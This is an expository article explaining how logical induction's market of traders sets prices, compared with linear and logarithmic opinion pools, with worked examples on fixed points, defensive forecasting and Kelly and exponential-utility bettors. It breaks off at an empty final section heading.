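# How Logical Induction's Market of Traders Combines Beliefs, Compared with Linear and Logarithmic Pooling

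## Opinion pools and logical induction

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same question into one, as when a government consults three epidemiologists. Researchers have compared formulas for this since at least the 1960s, and the two most prominent are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a yes/no question, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds.

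Logical induction is a much newer method than linear and logarithmic pooling. It aims to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, a problem that looks quite different from combining opinions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its probabilities are prices in a simulated market whose traders are betting strategies that a computer can carry out.

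A market price also combines opinions, at least informally. If one bettor thinks a statement is 90% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, and both trade, the price would probably end up somewhere between the two, as a pool of their probabilities would. No published proof appears to show which pooling rule, if any, the prices in logical induction follow.

### The two pooling rules

A question has a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Each of the n members of a group holds a probability distribution over the list, which is a nonnegative number for each answer, with the numbers summing to 1. A *pooling rule* is a function that takes the members' distributions and returns a single distribution. Both rules below also need nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ, one for each member, that sum to 1.

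For any sentence X, the *linear pool* of the distributions P₁, …, Pₙ is

L(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X).

Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, gives the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50%.

The *logarithmic pool* takes two steps. For each answer s on the list, one multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and divides by a total T:

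G(s) = P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ ÷ T,

where T is the sum of the same product over every answer on the list. The pooled probability of a sentence that covers several answers is then the sum of G over those answers.

Linear and logarithmic pools can differ even with two equally weighted members. Suppose the members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The linear pool is (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65. For the logarithmic pool, the product for "yes" is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the product for "no" is √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.245. These sum to 0.845 rather than 1, which is why the rule divides by T. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that a plain geometric mean does not always give a probability function. After the division, "yes" gets 0.6 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.71.

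Working in odds gives the same result more quickly. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. The geometric mean of 9 and 2/3 is about 2.45, and odds of 2.45 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.71. The logarithm of this geometric mean is the ordinary average of the log-odds, which is where the rule gets its name.

The logarithmic pool is higher here because 0.9 lies further from even odds than 0.4 does. The gap between the two pools widens fast as one member nears certainty. With 0.999 in place of 0.9, the linear pool is only about 0.70, while the logarithmic pool is 0.96. If one member with positive weight gives an answer probability 0, that answer's product is 0 whatever probabilities the others give it. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, call this the support-veto property. If every answer on the list gets a 0 from at least one such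 member, T is 0 and the logarithmic pool does not exist.

Statisticians usually count the veto as a defect, but it sometimes helps. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start from the same distribution over the results of two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails, so between them they know that the sequence was heads then tails. The logarithmic pool of their updated distributions gives that sequence probability 1, because it gives probability 0 to any sequence that either person has ruled out. The linear pool gives it 1/3. Baccelli and Stewart treat results of this kind as a serious argument for the logarithmic pool. Pettigrew and Weisberg are less impressed, partly because other rules can do the same, and partly because anyone who can report a probability for every sequence could more easily report what they saw.

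Neither formula determines the weights, so whoever does the pooling has to choose them. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine trusting one of the three epidemiologists less because her work is not directly on polio. Giving her a weight of 1/5 and the other two 2/5 each lowers the linear pool from 50% to 46%.

### Four properties of pools

Much of the literature compares pooling rules by checking which desirable properties each one has. Four of these properties matter for a comparison with a market.

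A rule is *eventwise* if the pooled probability of a sentence depends only on the members' probabilities for that same sentence. A group pooling its views on whether a coin will land heads should not need to know what its members think about global temperatures. The linear pool is eventwise because no other sentence appears in its formula, but the logarithmic pool is not, because T depends on the whole list.

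Elkin and Pettigrew give an example of this. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool over these three answers gives no rain about 0.515 (they print 0.52), although both men gave it 0.5. Merging heavy and light rain into one answer before pooling keeps no rain at exactly 0.5. So the logarithmic pool depends on how finely one divides the question. This problem doesn't arise with only two answers, since a member's probability for "no" follows from the probability for "yes".

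A pool satisfies *unanimity* if it keeps any probability that all its members share. For example, if everyone gives rain a probability of 0.7, the pool does too. The linear pool always satisfies unanimity. The logarithmic pool keeps the shared probabilities when the members agree about every answer on the list, but it may not when they agree about one sentence and differ on the rest, as Rodrigo and Stefan do.

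The third property, *external Bayesianity*, is about learning. To *condition* on evidence E is to replace the probability of X with the probability of X-and-E divided by the probability of E. A rule has this property if pooling and then conditioning on E gives the same result as having every member condition on E and then pooling. Suppose one member gives E probability 0.8 and, given E, gives X probability 0.9. Another gives E probability 0.2 and, given E, gives X probability 0.4. If both learn E and then pool linearly with equal weights, X again gets 0.65. If they pool first, X-and-E gets (0.72 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.40 and E gets 0.50, so conditioning on E gives X 0.80. The logarithmic pool gives 0.71 in either order.

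External Bayesianity is the main advantage of the logarithmic pool. The linear pool has it in general only if one member gets all the weight. This failure may be less serious than it looks, because Raiffa proved in 1968 that the linear pool gives the same result before and after updating if the weights also change with the evidence. Each member's weight is multiplied by the probability that member gave to E, and the weights are then rescaled. In the example, the equal weights become 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the matching result, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Elkin and Pettigrew think weights should often change this way, because someone who thought the evidence likely has a better record than someone who thought it unlikely, and so deserves more say afterwards. The linear formula doesn't adjust the weights, so the person who sets them has to.

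Last, a set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability across logically related sentences. For example, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must sum to 1, and a sentence can't have a higher probability than anything it implies. The linear pool is coherent because averaging coherent distributions gives a coherent distribution. The logarithmic pool is also coherent, because of the division by T, as long as it uses a single list of answers. Pooling the rain forecasts over the three-way list and then over the two-way list would give two different probabilities for no rain.

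When the list has at least three answers, no rule that draws on more than one member has all four properties. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that for such lists the linear pools are the only rules that are eventwise and preserve agreement on each single sentence, and that the only externally Bayesian linear pools are those that follow a single member. With only two answers, the logarithmic pool has all four properties.

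### Why unproven mathematics is a problem

The pooling literature mostly assumes that members have coherent beliefs. This is a mild idealisation for questions about weather or polio, but it is far less realistic for mathematics.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1+1=2" implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. Under the laws of probability, a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation forces the claim's probability to 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly say about 10%, but the laws of probability don't allow that answer.

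Probability theory handles only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Imagine a computer with a known program and an unknown input. Uncertainty about the input is ordinary uncertainty about the world, which one reduces by looking. But someone who knows both the program and the input can still be uncertain about the output because they haven't finished the calculation. They can reduce that uncertainty by thinking harder, without any new observation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later writers proposed relaxing the rule about implication until somebody has proved the implication in question, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

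Pooling does not solve this problem. If every member is coherent in this demanding sense, they all give each theorem probability 1, and so do both pools. Members can disagree about a theorem only if some of them are unsure about logic, and those members are incoherent.

### Shares, traders and plausible worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues use a market in place of the laws of probability. Every sentence in some formal language, such as Goldbach's conjecture or a claim about what a particular program will output, has a *share* that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market lists a *price* for each share, between 0 and 1 dollar, at which anyone may buy or sell. The price represents a probability. If a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 75 cents on day 40, then the reasoner whose beliefs the market represents gives the conjecture a 75% probability that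 day. This reasoner is like a market maker, who must take the other side of every trade.

Proven sentences reach the market gradually through a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that publishes a finite set of them each day and never withdraws one. The standard example publishes every theorem on day n that has a proof of at most n characters from the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic. The process could also be a database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs.

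A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and agrees with everything proven by day n. If nothing has been proven about two sentences, φ and ψ, there are four kinds of plausible world, one for each combination of true and false. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", worlds that make both false are no longer plausible. Some plausible worlds may be mathematically impossible, but they remain plausible until the deductive process has published enough to rule them out.

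A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy takes the history of prices up to and including that day's and returns an order, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. A trader may sell shares it does not own, which amounts to promising the payout. The order must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price can produce only a tiny change in the order. This condition allows an algorithm to find suitable prices.

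*Logical Induction* illustrates continuity with a trader that compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The shares cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps a cent. As the two prices approach each other, the order shrinks continuously to zero.

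A trader's *net worth* in a plausible world is its cash, which may be negative, plus what its shares would pay in that world. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above, which roughly means it can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

The paper's example is a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the proof comes out on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent 49.50 dollars, and there is still a plausible world in which 1+1=2 is false and the shares are worthless. In that world its net worth is −49.50 dollars, the lowest it will ever be. From day 100 onwards the sentence is true in every plausible world and each share is worth a dollar, so the trader has gained 50 cents for every day it has traded, which comes to 50 dollars on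 day 100 and 500 dollars on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because this gain grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds 49.50 dollars.

To exploit the market, a trader needs limited possible losses as well as unlimited possible gains. If the trader uses the same strategy on a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, then after 1,000 days it is 500 dollars up in some plausible worlds and 500 dollars down in others, and both figures keep growing. Its possible losses have no limit, so this does not count as exploitation. It shouldn't count, because the trader has only made an ever larger bet on something that nobody will settle.

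A trader can exploit a market using only sentences that never get settled. Suppose the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ" but can never prove either one. A trader who bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents paid 5 dollars for shares now worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can keep buying.

### The criterion and the algorithm

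The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader computable in polynomial time exploit the prices. A trader is computable in polynomial time if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Any sequence of daily prices that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor* relative to the deductive process.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept at its own odds and that together guarantee it a loss. The classical defence of probability theory is that a rational reasoner must be immune to every Dutch book. But a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can build one, so full immunity requires knowing all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement in two ways. They consider only traders with limited computing power, and they require only that no such trader can make unlimited gains while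 risking a bounded loss. A logical inductor can lose money to a clever trader for a while, as long as its total loss stays bounded.

The logical induction criterion is a pass-or-fail test of a whole infinite sequence of prices. Unlike a pooling rule, it is defined without weights or a group of members whose beliefs are to be combined. Traders appear in the definition only as possible exploiters of the prices, considered one at a time.

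The logical induction criterion does not imply a pooling rule for any given day. *Logical Induction* proves that two markets whose prices differ on only finitely many days either both meet the criterion or both fail it. One can therefore take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. Suppose that on day 23 the only people betting on some sentence hold probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The price that day could be 0.65, as in the linear pool, 0.71, as in the logarithmic pool, or 0, and the market would meet the criterion in each case as long as its prices on the other days came from a logical inductor.

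The existence of logical inductors is a separate result. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, defines the criterion and states the theorem that a computable sequence of prices can meet it for any deductive process, but omits the construction. The longer paper gives the construction, an algorithm called LIA. Each day, LIA applies a budget and a starting weight to each trader in a growing list, adds up their orders, and uses a fixed-point calculation to set prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing.

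Only the algorithm combines beliefs, so the question of which pooling rule logical induction follows is about LIA and algorithms like it. There are many such algorithms. Changing LIA's prices on a single day gives a different algorithm that also meets the criterion, and the paper leaves open the order in which LIA lists its traders.

The inputs also differ. A pooling rule takes probabilities, whereas LIA takes orders, which are quantities of shares that vary with the price. A pool needs only a member's probability, say 0.9, and a weight for that member. A trader's belief of 0.9 is not enough for LIA, because it doesn't specify how many shares the trader would buy at 50, 70 or 89 cents.

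## How the market sets its prices each day

Each day, LIA sets new prices using the prices from all earlier days and the sentences that the deductive process has published. This is difficult because the traders' orders depend on today's prices, while today's prices have to take account of the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with two subroutines. TradingFirm merges the traders' orders into a single order, and MarketMaker then searches for prices at which that order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

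### Adding up the orders

The list of traders has to include every trader computable in polynomial time, but no general method can determine whether a given program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial f that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader orders nothing that day. The list includes every polynomial-time trader, along with many programs that never produce a strategy.

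Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n. TradingFirm trims each order to fit the trader's budget, shrinks it by a fixed multiplier, and adds the results into one combined order. If, after these adjustments, one trader would buy 3 shares of φ at some price and another would sell 2, the combined order at that price is to buy 1 share, which is the net demand for φ.

Net demand is a formula that takes a full list of today's prices and gives the number of shares of each sentence that the traders together would buy or sell. Some traders compare the prices of different sentences, so the net demand for φ can also depend on the price of ψ, and LIA has to set all the prices together. The formula combines prices and rational numbers using only addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and division by values of at least 1. These operations are all continuous, and a computer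 can evaluate them exactly at any rational prices.

On any day the formula involves only finitely many sentences, and every other sentence gets a price of 0. Early on, a sentence that no trader has mentioned and its negation both have price 0. These zeros are a default and don't reflect anyone's opinion.

### Prices at which the order cannot gain

Write P for a list of prices and D(φ, P) for the net demand for φ at those prices. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a map that turns any list of prices into a new one:

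new price of φ = max(0, min(1, P(φ) + D(φ, P))).

The map adds net demand to the old price, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If φ costs 50 cents and net demand is 0.3 shares, the new price is 80 cents. If net demand is 2 shares, the sum is $2.50, which the map lowers to $1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, and *Logical Induction* acknowledges that this is odd, but the map is only a device for the proof.

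A fixed point is a list of prices that the map leaves unchanged. Brouwer's theorem says that any continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself has at least one fixed point. If the combined order involves k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides running from 0 to 1. The cut-off keeps the new prices inside the cube, and the map is continuous because the orders are continuous in the prices. With only one sentence, the graph of the map is a continuous curve that crosses a square from its left edge to its right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the new price equals the old one.

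At a fixed point, the map leaves every sentence's price unchanged. When net demand for a sentence is zero, any price satisfies this. Positive demand raises any price below 1, so the price must be 1, and negative demand lowers any price above 0, so the price must be 0. The combined order therefore buys only at one dollar, the most a share can be worth, and sells only at zero, even though each share sold may cost it a dollar.

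In a world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the day's gain is the sum over all sentences of

D(φ, P) × (W(φ) − P(φ)).

At a fixed point none of these terms is positive, so the combined order can't gain in any world, including worlds that break the rules of logic, such as one where φ and "not φ" are both true. MarketMaker therefore doesn't need information about which sentences have been proven or how sentences are related. If the prices respect some logical relation, it is because of how traders bet.

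Suppose the two bettors from earlier, who think a sentence is 90% and 40% likely, order 0.9 − p and 0.4 − p shares respectively at price p, ignoring budgets and multipliers. Net demand is 1.3 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.65. At that price the first trader buys a quarter of a share and the second sells the same amount, leaving the market maker with no shares. Net demand is 1.3 at p = 0 and −0.7 at p = 1, so neither end is a fixed point and 0.65 is the only one. This price is also the equally weighted linear pool of 0.9 and 0.4, though this match depends on how many shares each trader orders at a given price.

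Applying the map repeatedly fails to find the fixed point, even here. Between 0.3 and 1 the map takes p to 1.3 − p, so a price that starts at 50 cents goes to 80 cents, back to 50, and so on forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way of reaching it, so MarketMaker needs another method.

### The search over rational prices

MarketMaker searches by brute force through all finite lists of rational prices in a fixed sequence. It returns the first list at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, where n is the day. This limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

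MarketMaker can check a list of prices in finite time because only the sentences in the combined order matter. With k such sentences there are 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, and MarketMaker computes the gain in each. This is far too slow in practice (30 sentences already give over a billion combinations), but LIA was never meant for practical use.

The search always ends because of the small allowance of 2⁻ⁿ. At an exact fixed point, the largest gain in any world is zero or less. That gain changes continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in a small region around the fixed point. That region contains rational prices, and the search eventually reaches one of them. Without the allowance, the search might never end, because the fixed points could all be irrational.

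In the example with two bettors, the allowance makes a large difference early on. On day 2, every price from 0.44 to 0.80 keeps the gain under 25 cents. A search that tried 0, 1 and 1/2 in that order would return 1/2, well below the fixed point. By day 10 the price has to lie between about 0.6486 and 0.6508, and a search through fractions in order of increasing denominator would return 13/20, or 0.65.

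The allowances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the sum of any number of them is less than 1. The combined order's total gain therefore stays below a dollar in every world, so TradingFirm doesn't exploit the prices. No single polynomial-time trader exploits them either, because the budgets and multipliers limit what all the other traders together can lose. If one trader had unlimited gains, TradingFirm would have them too.

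The trader that exploited the 50-cent market by buying one share of "1+1=2" every day can't exploit LIA this way. It orders one share at every price, so if it were the only trader, net demand would never be zero and the only fixed point would be a price of 1 dollar. The allowance lets MarketMaker set the price slightly lower, but the price must still be at least 75 cents on day 2 and 99.9 cents on day 10, so the trader's total gain stays below a dollar. A trader that bought one share of any other sentence every day would push up its price in the same way, even if the sentence were false, until the trader's budget ran out or other traders bet against the sentence.

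### Why orders must be continuous

Traders can bet on sentences about the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A standard construction due to Gödel allows a sentence to refer to itself like this. Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 30 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 70 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price, so it could make unlimited profit by trading on a new sentence of this kind every day.

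The map has no fixed point in this case because it sends every price below 50 cents to 1 dollar and every other price to 0. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents.

The rules for traders forbid such a jump, but they allow a trader's order to change very steeply with price. A trader could buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share from 51 cents upwards, and change its order in a straight line in between. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, so 50 cents is a fixed point. χ is false at that price, but a second trader who tries to profit by selling it can lose money. If the second trader sells half a share at every price, the fixed point drops to 49.5 cents, which makes χ true, and the second trader has to pay out 50 cents after receiving about 25.

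Garrabrant and colleagues' Paradox Resistance theorem generalizes this. Let r be any rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and for each day n, let the nth sentence be true exactly when its own price on day n is below r. In every logical inductor, not just LIA, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to r as n grows.

The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the price is below r by more than some fixed margin on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days are all true, and the deductive process will eventually prove them, since checking a past price is just a calculation. A trader could buy on those days, with an order that tapers off as the price nears r, and collect a dollar for each share that cost less than r. If it waited for old bets to settle before making many new ones, its possible losses would stay limited while its gains grew forever. The same argument, with selling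 in place of buying, rules out prices that are too high by more than a fixed margin on infinitely many days.

The theorem doesn't determine whether the price on a given day is slightly above or below r. With r = 0.8, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. If traders could efficiently pick out days on which these sentences were true more than 80% of the time, they would buy at about 80 cents and profit.

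The condition can be relaxed somewhat. *Market Logic I*, a later restatement of the market, uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that can give a range of values at a single point. This allows a trader to buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, sell one share when it is above, and accept any order between the two at exactly 50 cents. Then 50 cents is a fixed point again, with an order of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a similar option among the variations on their framework. The paradox requires a trader who insists on selling at exactly 50 cents, which is still not allowed.

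### When there are several fixed points

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more, as can be checked by applying the formula for the map to an example. Suppose one trader orders 4(p − 0.5) shares and another orders 0.5 − p. The second trader buys below 50 cents and sells above, as traders normally do. The first does the reverse and buys more as the price rises, as someone might who took a high price as a sign that other people knew something. The definition of a trader allows this, since the order is continuous and easy to compute.

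Net demand is 3(p − 0.5) shares, where p is the price in dollars. It is zero at a price of 0.5. At a price of 1 it is 1.5 shares, but the price can't rise further. At a price of 0 it is −1.5 shares, but the price can't fall further. So 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, and at each of them the combined order can't profit in any world. MarketMaker may return any of the three.

The rising order makes more than one fixed point possible. For a single sentence, if net demand always falls as the price rises, there is exactly one fixed point, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.4. With several sentences there can be infinitely many. If the trader who bets on the gap between φ and "not not φ" is alone in the market, it places no order when the two prices are equal, so every pair of equal prices is a fixed point, from 0 and 0 to 1 and 1.

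All three prices are exact fixed points, so a smaller allowance wouldn't rule any of them out. The search returns the first acceptable prices it finds, and the 2016 paper doesn't specify the order in which it should try the rational numbers. A search that tries 0 first returns 0, and one that tries 1/2 first returns 1/2.

A pool's distributions and weights determine its answer, but LIA's answer also depends on the order of its search. If two copies of LIA with the same traders, budgets and price history searched in different orders, one could give a sentence probability 0 on the same day that the other gave it probability 1.

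The extreme prices in this example wouldn't last, though. At a price of 1 dollar, the first trader buys two shares a day and loses 2 dollars a day in any world where the sentence is false. If the sentence remains unsettled, the trader soon uses up its budget. The second trader risks nothing by selling at 1 dollar, so its order remains and brings the price back to 50 cents. But this argument doesn't limit how often new traders of the first kind join the market.

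### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing a probability so that a known bettor can't profit is older than logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the size of the bet at every possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability p, and Reality announces an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p), the same formula as the combined order's gain when there is only one sentence.

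Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising, whatever Reality does. If S is zero somewhere, Forecaster announces a p where it is zero. If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1, and if S is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Because S is continuous, one of these cases always applies. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, traces the result back to Levin's 1976 work on tests of randomness.

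Defensive forecasting faces the same problem of several answers, and its published procedures settle it differently. One can see this by applying them to the net demand 3(p − 0.5):

- The rule that Vovk and colleagues use in their proof always prefers a zero of S, so it gives 0.5.
- In their experiments they look for the zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, keeping the right half if S is positive at the midpoint and the left half otherwise. Here S is exactly zero at the first midpoint, so the procedure keeps the left half and after ten halvings ends at about 0.0005.
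- Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, first check whether S is zero or more at p = 1, and forecast 1 if so. Here it is 1.5, so they forecast 1.

The three procedures give quite different probabilities for the same bets, and in each case the bettor can gain at most a tiny fraction of a cent. When S falls steadily as p rises, as with 1.3 − 2p, all three give the same probability up to rounding.

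Vovk and colleagues also dealt with a version of the paradoxical sentence, a sequence described by the statistician Philip Dawid in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 0.5 is therefore too low, and every other forecast is too high. Against this sequence, defensive forecasts built from enough continuous bets tend to 0.5, as the prices do in Paradox Resistance. Someone who reads the forecasts with limited precision cannot detect the error.

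If Skeptic's bets may jump, Vovk shows that Forecaster can still limit Skeptic's average gain by picking the forecast at random, and that a tiny amount of randomness is enough. Against the bettor who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, Forecaster can announce 49.9 or 50.1 cents with equal chances. The bettor then gains a tenth of a cent on average, whether the sentence is true or false. This works because Reality chooses the outcome before the random draw. It fails for χ, because the truth of χ depends on the price drawn.

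In the defensive forecasting game, Reality settles each question in the same round, whereas LIA's sentences may go years without a proof or never get one. When Vovk covers questions with many possible answers, the forecast is a probability distribution over the answers, so it sums to 1 from the start. MarketMaker prices each sentence separately, and on a given day it can set a price of 60 cents for both φ and "not φ" if no trader bets on the mismatch.

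Defensive forecasting has already been used to combine opinions. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) applies it to a learner who hears several experts' forecasts on yes/no questions. The method also handles experts whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own forecast, much as a trader's order depends on the price.

Forecasts that deny a bettor any profit can still be poor if the bettor is crude. Perdomo and Recht start with a forecaster whose only goal is to make the average forecast match the average outcome. The forecaster can forecast 0 in the first round and then just repeat the previous outcome, and after 1,000 rounds the two averages will differ by at most 0.001. In LIA, the combined order eventually includes every polynomial-time trader, so it includes better traders as well as crude ones. On any given day, though, the prices account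 only for the traders who have joined so far.

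## Which pooling rule the price follows

In the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4, the price was 0.65 because each bettor ordered one share for every dollar of difference between its belief and the price. The same two beliefs can also give 0.5, 0.71 or any price in between if the bettors size their orders differently.

Suppose that every trader holds a probability q for one sentence and orders x shares at price p, where a negative x means a sale. Traders in LIA need not hold a probability, but a pool can only combine the beliefs of those that do. Suppose also that traders are price takers, meaning that they ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. In each case below, traders want fewer shares as the price rises, so net demand is zero at only one price, and MarketMaker returns that price up to its small allowance. The optimist has a belief of 0.9, the pessimist has a belief of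 0.4, and each has 1 dollar.

### Orders proportional to the disagreement

The simplest trader orders s(q − p) shares, where s is a positive number that sets the scale of its betting. Net demand is zero when

p = (s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ) ÷ (s₁ + … + sₙ),

which is a linear pool with weights proportional to s. If the optimist bets three times as heavily as the pessimist, the price moves from 0.65 to (2.7 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.775.

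A trader would bet like this if it maximised its expected gain, x(q − p), minus a penalty of x² ÷ 2s for the size of the order. A larger s therefore means a smaller penalty for large orders. The weights come from the traders' orders, whereas someone must choose the weights for a pool. A trader that places large orders gets a large weight, even if its forecasts are bad.

### Kelly bettors

A bettor who stakes everything on each favourable gamble has the highest expected profit, but over a long series of gambles it will almost certainly go broke. A *Kelly bettor* instead stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. This also maximises the geometric average of its possible final wealths, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them.

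If a bettor with wealth w buys x shares at price p, it ends up with w + (1 − p)x dollars if the sentence is true and w − px if it is false. A Kelly bettor therefore chooses x to maximise

q ln(w + (1 − p)x) + (1 − q) ln(w − px).

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

x = w(q − p) ÷ (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the same for every bettor, so it doesn't affect the price at which the orders balance. Dropping it leaves w(q − p), the simple order from before with wealth in place of s. The price is therefore the linear pool of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this in two ways, from the logarithm and from the requirement that the losers' stakes exactly cover the winners' payouts. They describe their proof as a simplified version of an older result by Rubinstein.

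With the optimist and the pessimist, the price is again 0.65. The optimist spends about 71 cents on 1.10 shares, and the pessimist sells the same number. These orders are more than four times the size of the simple traders' quarter-share orders, but the price is the same because the buy and sell orders are larger by the same factor.

Many gamblers find Kelly betting too risky and stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λq + (1 − λ)p, a mix of the bettor's own belief and the market price. The price is then a linear pool with weights proportional to λw. If the optimist bets half the Kelly amount and the pessimist bets the full amount, the price drops to (0.45 + 0.4) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.57.

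### Exponential utility

Kelly bettors take larger risks as they get richer, but a trader with *exponential utility* takes the same risks at any level of wealth. It values a final wealth of W dollars at −exp(−aW), where a is a positive number that measures its dislike of risk. An extra 100 dollars multiplies all these values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which bets the trader prefers. Economists call 1/a the trader's risk tolerance.

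Such a trader maximises −q exp(−a(1 − p)x) − (1 − q) exp(apx). Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(ax) = (odds of q) ÷ (odds of p), and taking logarithms gives

x = (log-odds of q − log-odds of p) ÷ a.

Orders now depend on differences in log-odds, so they balance when the log-odds of the price equal the average of the traders' log-odds, with each trader weighted by 1/a, which is the logarithmic pool. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally cautious, the price is about 0.71.

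According to Chakraborty and Das, in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, David Pennock showed in his 1999 thesis that logarithmic utility leads to a linear pool and exponential utility to a logarithmic one. In related work on traders with constant risk aversion, *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) argue that markets can provide a foundation for the "expert weights" used in pooling. These weights are a little odd, though, because under exponential utility they depend only on how much money each expert is willing to lose.

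Betting also explains the veto in the logarithmic pool. As q approaches 1, the log-odds of q grow without limit, and so does the trader's order at any price below 1 dollar. A trader who is certain is willing to bet without limit, so it can move the price all the way to its own belief, whereas a Kelly bettor who is certain stops once it has spent its whole wealth. This is why replacing 0.9 with 0.999 moved the logarithmic pool so much further than the linear pool.

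With more than two possible answers, the prices depend on whether traders bet on each sentence separately. Rodrigo and Stefan, from the earlier example, disagree about heavy and light rain but both give no rain 0.5. If they have exponential utility and each choose one overall portfolio of shares in the three answers, the prices form a logarithmic pool over all three, with no rain at about 0.515. If they instead use the formula above on each sentence separately, heavy and light rain each cost about 24 cents and no rain costs 50. Buying one share of each then costs 98 cents and is certain to pay a dollar. In a larger market, another trader would probably notice this and push the prices up.

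### Bettors who stake everything

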